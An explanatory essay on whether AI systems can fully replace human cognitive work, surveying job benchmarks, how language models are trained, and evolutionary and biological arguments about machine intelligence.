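# Whether AI systems can fully replace human cognitive work

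## What full replacement would mean and how language models are made

Artificial intelligence already does some of the cognitive work people are paid to do, and researchers disagree about whether it could do all of it. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted that models might be six to twelve months away from doing everything software engineers do. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, compares his forecast with one from 1965, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, the economist Daron Acemoglu believes that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different and that people should pair the two.

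### What "replace" can mean

Cognitive work is work that produces a decision, a plan, an analysis or a text, and that a person could in principle do at a computer. It includes a surgeon's diagnosis but not her incision. Machines have been taking over parts of this work for centuries. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) uses "AI" for any relationship in which an artefact appears to perform human cognitive labour. Her examples include the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person workers paid to wake them by tapping on their windows. Hardly anyone disputes that machines can replace people in some cognitive work, but people disagree about whether AI systems can replace them in all of it.

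People in this debate use "replace" for three different claims: that machines can do each task, that machines can do whole jobs unaided, and that employers and institutions actually use machines in place of people. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that surveys AI specialists about their forecasts, has asked about versions of the first two. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when people could build machines that do the same for any occupation. It told those asked about tasks to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents asked about occupations gave considerably later dates, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do any occupation. Either the respondents read the questions loosely,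 or they think a job contains something that a list of its tasks leaves out.

Radiology is the standard example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and that hospitals are short of radiologists. Besides reading a scan, a radiologist checks it against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, tells people the result and signs the report. The case shows that progress on the job's best-known task has not eliminated the need for radiologists. It does not show that machines can't do the rest of the job, because an ageing population explains part of the shortage.

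*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) offers a model of why. Employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, and the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to separate those tasks. If the cost is low, AI takes some tasks and the job shrinks; if it is high, AI makes the worker better at the job and the worker stays. In both cases a human does whatever the machine does not, so the model explains how jobs survive partial automation but reveals little about a machine that could do the entire bundle. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, also from Garicano's side of the argument, gives a further reason to doubt that such a machine would fully replace people. It argues that organisations allocate authority and settle conflicts as well as process information, and that a system that helps with this work may not be able to replace the people who do it.

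The available tests fall on different sides of these distinctions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests single tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. In its first results, as Gizmodo reported, expert graders judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to testing whole jobs. Its 240 projects are complete freelance commissions with a mean of 28.9 hours of human work, and a model succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept the result. However, it excludes projects that require direct contact with the client or evaluation over a long period, so it doesn't test those parts of a job. *Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI produced with the freelance marketplace Upwork, looks at actual use and finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows. Both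 companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and demand could shift even if AI still needs a good deal of help.

Full replacement means that AI systems can do all the cognitive work in every job at least as well as people, with no person needed to complete or correct it. This is separate from whether employers choose to replace people. A city might keep human judges out of preference or principle long after machines could match them, and a firm can dismiss its translators long before machines can do the work as well.

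### How a language model comes about

A language model is a neural network that engineers have trained to predict text. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights. The weights start at arbitrary values and training adjusts them, so nobody chooses them by hand.

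Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from The Yale Review, "deserved" should get a high probability after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program looks up the token that actually came next, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the right token would have been more probable. It repeats this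 with one stretch of text after another. The adjustments reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right token.

Pretraining teaches a network to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. They show it examples of instructions with good responses, and they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They might reward a response that a human rater prefers, or a correct solution to a mathematical problem. Developers have used similar methods to produce models that write intermediate tokens before the answer, and Keller and Eisenmann note that this improves performance on logic tasks.

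After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When someone types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The model can draw only on what training left in the weights and on the current text, which has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at one time. A mechanism called attention relates these tokens to one another. A window of a million tokens would hold roughly 750,000 English words. A session doesn't change the weights, so if a user spent Monday explaining how her office files its contracts, she will have to explain it again on Tuesday unless other software kept a note.

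Such software turns a language model into an AI system. A stored note is text that a program saves and later places back in the context window, and a tool is a program that the model can operate by writing commands. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the set-up for recent runs of the Remote Labor Index. Each model had a complete virtual desktop with more than thirty professional applications, could take a screenshot and then click or type, and had up to 24 hours per project. A second model, acting as critic, opened the finished files and checked them against the client's brief, and the first model revised its work until the critic found no more problems or the money ran out. This set-up doesn't change the model's weights, but the Center found that the critic improved results, so what a model can do depends partly on the software around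 it.

A human mind has a longer history. Natural selection shaped the genome, which guides the growth of a brain that spends about two decades learning by moving, watching and imitating. Culture supplies language, arithmetic and opinions, and work later teaches things that textbooks leave out. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) describe time scales of learning that range from the seconds it takes a person to get used to a sound, through hours and years, to the millennia of evolution. They count two for language models: a long pretraining, and then use, which does not change the weights.

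### The argument from origin

Many writers infer from this contrast that there is a limit to what language models can do. Mitchell, for example, argues that training on language alone might not be enough, because people actively seek information, have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do, while language models have no body and no desires of their own. Writers disagree about which missing ability matters most, but they argue in the same way.

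1. Human minds and language models arose in different ways.
2. Because of that difference, the models lack a specific ability that people have.
3. Some cognitive work requires that ability.
4. Nothing that engineers do later will supply it.

If all four statements are true, full replacement will never come.

Language models and human minds clearly arose in different ways. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) describes the way models learn language as radically different from the way children do. It also notes that training a model takes gigawatt-hours of energy, while a brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day. At that rate, a brain uses less than 11 megawatt-hours in thirty years, about a hundredth of a single gigawatt-hour. But a difference in origin, however large, does not prove a difference in ability. Planes were built rather than evolved, and they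 fly faster and farther than any bird without flapping their wings, though an airliner can't land on a branch. Anyone who argues from the difference in origin that AI can't fully replace human cognitive work has to identify something that AI can't do, and then show that somebody's work requires it.

The training procedure alone does not show what a language model can do. Keller and Eisenmann reject the common suggestion that a network trained only to predict the next token cannot have developed anything as complex as thought. They argue that simple objectives can produce complicated results, as in evolution, where animals came to defend territories and form social bonds in pursuit of survival and reproduction. This is a good reply to the inference that simple training means simple processing, but it does not establish that models have any particular ability, which has to be tested.

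The claim that nothing will ever supply the missing ability usually has the least evidence behind it. It rules out larger models, other kinds of training, robot bodies, better memory, and designs nobody has thought of yet, while most of the evidence concerns existing models. Even researchers who accept that something important is missing tend not to make this claim. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, and they recommend building AI that has one. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) attributes the gap between humanlike behaviour and humanlike cognitive structure to current ways of building models rather than to too little scale or data, and outlines learning architectures that might do better.

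Outlining a solution is easier than making it work. Fellous and colleagues also say that attempts to add continual learning, meaning lasting gains in knowledge and skill from experience after the first training, have degraded what the models learned originally. Models may therefore lack this ability for a long time. The claim that they will never gain it is poorly supported, which leaves the question open, but Simon's failed twenty-year prediction is a reminder that this doesn't mean they will gain it soon.

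### Three grades of limit

The claim that AI cannot do some cognitive work rules out more or less depending on the kind of limit involved. A limit in principle means that no computer could do the work. A limit of method means that no system built with today's methods could do it, though a different design might. A limit of present systems means that today's systems do not do it, though the next release might.

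The view that AI is limited in principle is easier to find as a reported opinion than as a worked-out argument about jobs. *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025), a paper on making guidance about historic buildings and sites easier to use, mentions in passing that many experts consider artificial general intelligence impossible by its nature, because machines at best simulate cognition. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the simulation does worse work. Simulated addition still gives the correct sum, and the product of cognitive work is more like that sum than like the water in a simulated flood. Anyone who argues that the limit applies to work has to show that the lack of real cognition makes the decision or the text worse.

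The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until the heat death of the universe. Their claim applies only to that method, and developers have since moved some way from it by adding images and sound to the training data and rewarding models for solving problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest similarly separate the question of whether cognition can be described as computation from the question of whether scaling up machine learning could feasibly recreate it, so a person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

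Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, finds that current models are mostly less efficient than humans at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. Findings like this should be dated, because performance can change quickly. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a client would accept. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8%, a sixfold rise, though that still meant failure on about five projects out of six.

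These grades are easy to confuse. Acemoglu's remark about two fundamentally different intelligences sounds like a claim about a limit in principle. In the same Business Today report, he makes the milder forecast that complex tasks will take longer to automate, since many jobs require judgement, reasoning along several dimensions and social skills. A reader could accept this forecast while rejecting his remark about intelligence.

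### An engineer and her pipes

A hypothetical case makes the disputed abilities easier to see. A city employs an engineer to decide which water pipes to replace over the next thirty years. The budget covers only a small part of the network each year, so most of her decisions are to leave a pipe in the ground.

She begins with decades of burst reports, soil surveys, handwritten repair cards from people who have retired, and maps that contradict one another. Most of this is irrelevant, and she cannot tell in advance which parts matter. Over her first years she also learns which district's reports are unreliable, which valves stick, and that pipes from one foundry fail early. The foundry problem is not recorded anywhere, so she has to work it out from a dozen repairs. Then she has to run the programme through changes of contractor, budget cuts and a new tram line that closes half the streets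 on her list, while keeping this year's choices consistent with a plan she made nine years ago.

A good deal of this divides into tasks that a machine could be given today and a person could check by the evening, such as summarising a folder of reports or ranking two hundred pipes by their risk of bursting. Whether the ranking is any good is a separate question, as is what to do when the riskiest pipe runs under a quiet lane and the second riskiest feeds a hospital. That choice calls for judgement, which means deciding what to do when the facts are incomplete and the aims conflict, and here the facts may stay incomplete for twenty years. If a main that she chose to leave alone in 2027 bursts in 2049 and floods the hospital's basement, investigators will ask who made the decision, why, and whether the reasons were sound at the time.

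## What human evolution shows about machine thought

The argument from origin is that machines face a limit because of the way human minds arose, but the same history is also used to argue the opposite. If evolution, which has no plan or foresight, could turn ordinary matter into thinking beings, then engineers, who do have plans, should be able to do it too. Chalmers (2010) states this argument in two premises in *The Singularity*, a philosophical paper on machines more intelligent than people.

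1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution produced it in that way, people can produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that human-level AI will come unless something keeps people from using their ability to build it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries, and he counts a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, judged only by what it does. Full replacement would require more, because an average human could not do most specialists' jobs.

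Because the first premise includes the words "mechanically and without miracles", anyone who thinks that evolution needed divine help, a non-physical mind or an extraordinary run of luck has to reject it. Someone who accepts it has few grounds left for rejecting the second premise. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

Even if both premises are true, there could still be some cognitive work that no computer can do, even in principle. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses those processes. Such a device would be an artificial mind, but it might not be a computer. His argument therefore counts against the view that only nature can make a thinker, but it doesn't refute the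 narrower claim that organisms do things no algorithm can.

### Two versions of the argument

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two easily confused arguments, one of which treats evolution as evidence about how difficult AI is to build.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
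3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the last. The step from evolution to engineers needs more support than it usually gets. It assumes that human ingenuity can roughly match blind selection over billions of years, which the history of life cannot show. Assuming that engineers can solve any problem doesn't help either, because they would then build thinking machines even if intelligence had been nearly impossible to evolve, and the evolutionary evidence would be irrelevant. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec took this step by analogy, pointing out that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. Engineers did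 succeed at flight, but they have not matched everything evolution produced. For example, nobody can yet build a machine that eats grass, heals its own wounds and bears young, as a cow does.

The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, relies on brute force rather than ingenuity. A genetic algorithm is a program that repeatedly generates variants of a design and keeps those that score best on some test. This version keeps the first two premises and adds that computers will soon be fast enough for such programs to match, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. Engineers could then produce a thinking machine without understanding how it thinks.

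Both versions depend on the premise that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. This premise does not follow from the fact that evolution produced it.

### Why nobody sees the failures

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possible universes. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both universes, every civilisation that studies its own past finds that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, because a planet where it didn't has nobody to do the studying. This is an observation selection effect, which occurs when the conditions needed to make an observation also limit what can be observed.

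Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and whether our own existence still counts as evidence depends on the answer. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

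Self-sampling gives different answers with and without self-indication in the following thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, the probability of heads is now 100/101, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred would be after tails. If you add self-indication, you should start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

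Applied to evolution, self-indication makes Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence if the two were equally likely beforehand. Biological evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would barely weaken that conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw so strong a conclusion on almost a priori grounds. They also mention a stranger consequence, which is that anyone who gives even the slightest initial chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Self-indication is a poor basis for a forecast because it decides a biological question with almost no biological evidence.

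The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice. Steps that evolved more than once can therefore help show how hard intelligence is to evolve, which self-sampling alone leaves open. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours much later, are also clever. A crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a food bucket out of a tube. Such convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities, suggests that getting from primitive nerves to a fairly clever animal is not exceedingly hard.

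The evidence has gaps. An octopus's brain may work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to writing a contract. All these animals also inherited nervous systems from a shared ancestor, and those systems may have evolved only by rare luck. In slides on the website of MIRI, an AI research institute, Shulman adds that the hard step may lie between a crow or a chimpanzee and a human. No other species has reached our level, though humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche.

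The timing of human evolution gives some evidence about that last stretch. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. If intelligence required several hard steps in a row, each taking longer on average than the planet's whole habitable life, the chance of completing *n* steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so the few planets that succeed tend to succeed late. The share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did is about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. For seven steps that is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. For a hundred steps it is less than one in a billion. A long chain of hard steps is therefore implausible, and under this model at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were only a few hard steps, the model cannot show how improbable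 they were.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the claim that evolution did not find intelligence hard, while the self-sampling assumption gives mixed, perhaps moderate, support. These results are more encouraging for AI than they sound, because any luck evolution needed matters less if it came early. Engineers who start with working computers don't have to repeat the origin of the first living cell, even if it was a one-in-a-trillion accident.

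### What it would cost to run evolution again

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having fast enough computers, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals. They estimate that simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution, in a run that lasts one year, would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is.

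The bottom of that range looks too low. The simplest neuron model they mention needs about one operation a second, and 10²⁵ neurons times a speed-up of 10⁹ gives 10³⁴. The most detailed model needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second, which does give the 10⁴⁴ at the top of the range. The slip, if it is one, doesn't affect their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶ operations a second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing power, estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100s. At around 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would together reach about 10²², which is still only about a billionth of the original lower figure and a trillionth of the corrected one.

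An engineer would not need to copy evolution so closely, because much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other traits unrelated to thought, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude, ten or twenty-five, and they doubt the reduction would be enough. In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) reach a far larger number by counting chemical events. They estimate that life on Earth has carried out 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² elementary operations, such as making or breaking a chemical bond, and suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to match nature's efficiency and sophistication. But most of those operations kept cells alive. They estimate that the brain accounts for at most a few percent of the operations in a human body, so the total is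 a bad measure of the computation needed to evolve thought.

This version of the argument therefore gives no reason to expect thinking machines soon. Its failure matters little for language models, because their developers have never tried to simulate the evolution of life.

### What fits into a genome

The calculation also assumes that engineers would have to reproduce billions of years of brain activity, though hardly any of it passed from one generation to the next. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which makes a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons whose strengths roughly correspond to a network's weights. Recording those strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox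 and its implications*, an essay for the same organisation, calls this the genome information bottleneck. The essay puts the genome at 400 megabytes, but even a much larger discrepancy would not change the conclusion.

Evolution therefore can't have set the connections in a human brain one by one. It could do so only for very simple animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons have about 7,000 synapses. The human genome can instead hold rules for growing a brain, some basic instincts and a way of learning. Erdil concludes that evolution is more like designing a network and its training method than like training the network. People who liken pretraining to evolution, as if both filled a blank network with knowledge, miss this difference.

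In AI, the counterpart of evolution is the work of researchers, who try out designs and training methods and keep those that succeed. The pressure comes from customers rather than from the need to survive, as it did for animals.

### Thirty years of brain activity

If most of what an adult knows comes from learning, one can compare the computation a brain does in growing up with the computation used to train a model. Erdil puts the brain's activity at the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known model at the time and 50 to 5,000 times the brain's total. The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.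 But even if it is ten times too high, training the model took more computation than the brain does in thirty years.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the models' weaknesses come from getting less computation than a person does while learning. The models also get far more text than anyone could read. Erdil infers that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, while language models have the advantage in others. For example, many can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy.

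A model that uses as much computation as a brain won't necessarily have a brain's abilities. A large modern supercomputer that spent a year forecasting the weather would perform more operations than a brain does in thirty years, and it would learn nothing. A synapse firing is also only roughly equivalent to an arithmetic operation. Most importantly, a count of the brain's operations leaves out the work of designing the brain, because a baby starts with a learning system that evolution has already tested on an enormous number of ancestors.

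Researchers can test far fewer designs at full scale than evolution, which had quadrillions of individuals. Today's largest data center can do more than 20 training runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023 (Lee, 2025). Training GPT-4 took at least as much computation as Erdil's highest estimate for thirty years of brain activity, so one data center could give twenty designs a month something like a complete human upbringing. Researchers can also examine a failed design and work out what went wrong, which was not possible in evolution.

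### What animals can do at birth

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from the same bottleneck as Erdil, but in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) he argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the burrow of its biological parents. In humans, he thinks, innate wiring provides a scaffold that makes learning quick. For example, babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and then learn which faces belong to whom. He describes two nested loops, an outer one in which evolution shapes the wiring rules and an inner one in which each animal learns.

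Erdil and Zador agree that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, but they differ over how much a short set of rules can achieve. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, found that a short code can carry a good deal of ability in artificial networks. The researchers trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and trained a much smaller network, their "genome", to generate those weights. When the genome was 322 times smaller than the network it described, the generated network read 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

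Zador had also hoped that squeezing the wiring through a bottleneck would leave general rules that speed up later learning, but the results were mixed. On a harder task, recognising objects in colour photographs, the generated network started out more accurate but then learned no faster. Networks that began with the digit wiring learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than networks that began at random. Results were better when the researchers reused only the first layers of the photograph network to read house numbers. These are small image tasks, so the results are weak evidence about whether human reasoning depends on innate wiring.

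Zador argues from the biology that what people call general intelligence is so closely fitted to human abilities that only a machine with a brain-like structure can match it. In his version of the comparison between planes and birds, a plane can't dive into the water to catch a fish, as some birds do. If he is right, language models are limited by how they are built, because they lack such a structure.

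Events since 2019 count against this argument for at least part of cognitive work. Zador wrote at the time that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and he recommended aiming for the intelligence of a mouse first. The best model in the first GDPval results came close to matching professionals on single tasks without first learning animal skills such as stalking prey. A defender of Zador could argue that the models succeed because people's innate abilities shaped all the text they trained on. That may well be right, but it also means that a machine can acquire some of the products of a brain without being built like one.

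### Moravec's paradox

Zador quotes a passage from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* that is still the usual explanation of why some tasks are easier for AI than others. Moravec had observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that matching a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving draw on a billion years of evolution, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and seems difficult only because people have not yet become good at it. If he was right, much office work should be easier to automate than plumbing.

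Erdil thinks evolution has refined a skill only if the skill is old and has mattered a great deal for survival or reproduction. Age alone is not enough, since basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. The skills evolution has refined now vary little between people, which makes them look easy. Nearly everyone controls their muscles well, while one mathematician may achieve ten times as much as another. Erdil therefore tentatively suggests that the tasks machines take over early will tend to be those in which the best people far outperform the typical person after equal training.

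In December 2024 he used this reasoning to predict the order in which AI would take over tasks. The abstract parts of mathematics and science would be among the first, along with software engineering. AI would also take on substantial parts of senior management, although managers would keep their posts for social and legal reasons. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer to replace.

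Mathematics has gone much as he expected, and AI systems have now solved problems that mathematicians had left open. Programmers hand over much of their coding to AI, but even Amodei's forecast put the automation of all their work in the future. The prediction about management is hard to check, because a firm with human managers fits it whether or not AI has made them more productive. Plumbers and surgeons are still working, as predicted, but less than two years is too short to show which workers AI will take longest to replace.

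AI systems still fail on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though none of them requires manual skill. Unless these failures come mainly from the visual parts of the projects, the distinction between evolutionarily old and new skills does not predict which desk work will remain for humans.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is real. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argued that nobody has tested it. A test would have to take a broad sample of tasks and rate how hard each is for people and for machines. AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. They ignore tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and seldom work on predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. When such tasks are left out, the rest are bound to look like a paradox. This is another selection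 effect that makes a pattern look stronger than it is.

Narayanan also questions whether abstract reasoning is a separate skill. The programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed domains with fixed rules. Reasoning about a legal dispute takes common sense, which by Moravec's own account rests on the older part of the mind that is harder to reproduce. Narayanan suspects that feedback matters more than evolutionary age. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments immediately and accurately. The success in mathematics fits this explanation as well as it fits Erdil's, because a program can check a formal proof. Erdil himself expects software work to be automated early partly because there is so much code to learn from, a reason unrelated to the skill's evolutionary age.

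Some skills once thought hard for machines have become easier. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until performance improved sharply around 2012, and self-driving cars now operate on public roads. The paradox therefore does not establish that plumbing will take a long time to automate or that legal work will be automated soon.

### From some machine to language models

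Chalmers mentions four ways people might reach human-level AI: simulating a brain neuron by neuron, evolving programs through variation and selection, writing the program by hand, or building a system that learns. He doubts writing it by hand will work and leaves the others open. His argument supports the claim that some such route exists, and language models are only one kind of system that learns.

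Extending the argument from evolution to language models requires a further premise, that predicting text, followed by training with rewards, can produce every ability that cognitive work requires. The history of life provides no example of this, since no animal became intelligent by reading. Humans are the only known system that can do all human cognitive work, and they have innate brain wiring, a body, and neural connections that keep changing throughout life. This doesn't prove that these features are necessary, because evolution could not have produced a system without them. The premise may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from what language models can do.

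If language models stopped improving tomorrow, that would be evidence of a limit of the method, and Chalmers's conclusion about machines in general would still stand. Similarly, many inventors built flapping machines that never left the ground, but birds were still evidence that flight was possible, and the Wright brothers later achieved it with fixed wings.

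## Whether only living things can choose goals and find new uses

Even if evolution shows that thinking machines are possible, those machines might have to be alive. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that no computer or robot, however powerful, could even in principle have general intelligence, because it can't discover new opportunities in its surroundings. They think every organism can do this, even a bacterium in a limited way.

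They call such an opportunity an "affordance", a term from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is anything in the surroundings that helps or hinders an agent as it pursues a goal. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door is an obstacle to entering. Most of their examples are uses of objects. People make screwdrivers to turn screws, but also use them to open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can be a paperweight or a tractor's chassis, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and one of its corners can crack a coconut. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can know all the uses in advance, not that the uses are infinite. Their argument has four premises.

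1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can handle only what its makers defined in advance and what follows from that by deduction.
4. Organisms can find new affordances because they maintain themselves, and so have needs that make some things matter to them.

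If the first three are true, no algorithm can have general intelligence. The fourth explains how people can do what algorithms can't. Roli and colleagues define an algorithm as any process that could run on a universal Turing machine, an abstract model of a general-purpose computer, so the argument covers every language model. It applies to jobs only if some cognitive work requires finding new affordances, which is plausible. For example, a hospital manager who turns the car park into a testing site during an epidemic has found a new use for it.

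### Why being alive might matter

The premise about organisms relies on an idea from theoretical biology called organizational closure. Cells contain structures that steer chemical processes without being changed themselves, such as enzymes that speed up reactions, and biologists call these structures constraints. A system has organizational closure if each of its constraints depends on others to produce it and also helps produce others.

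Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives the example of a free-living cell, whose chemical reactions make proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the cell's tightly regulated interior, which stays that way because a membrane controls what enters and leaves. The membrane is made of those same fats and proteins. The cell is closed only in the sense that its parts produce one another, since it needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside. A car's parts, such as its pistons and cylinders, also depend on one another, but they don't make one another.

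A cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Jaeger argues that it therefore has a goal, staying alive, which nobody assigned to it. Having this goal doesn't require consciousness or even a nervous system. A program has nothing comparable at stake, because someone can save a copy, delete the program and reload it years later, and it will run as well as before.

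Jaeger finds three differences between organisms and algorithms. The first is self-manufacture, which lets organisms set their own goals, while people supply an algorithm's goals through its instructions, training data and the score it has to improve. The second is embodiment, by which he means that organisms have no division between software and hardware. Genes carry the instructions for enzymes, and the cell needs those enzymes to read its genes, whereas a program never builds the computer it runs on. The third is that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and most problems are not precisely defined. An algorithm works in a "small world" of explicit data, where every problem has a defined start, goal and set of possible steps.

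Organisms and computers do differ in these ways, but it is less clear that the differences explain which of them can find new uses. Moss has organizational closure but can't plan a testing site, so closure is not enough, and the argument still needs evidence that it is necessary. Jaeger points out that bacteria have evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins, which he takes to show that even simple organisms can identify what is relevant. But bacteria didn't choose those mechanisms, which came from natural selection. If a mechanism produced by selection can identify what is relevant, one produced by training might too. The bacterium's mechanism serves its own survival while the model's serves someone else's purpose, but that doesn't show that the model's works less well.

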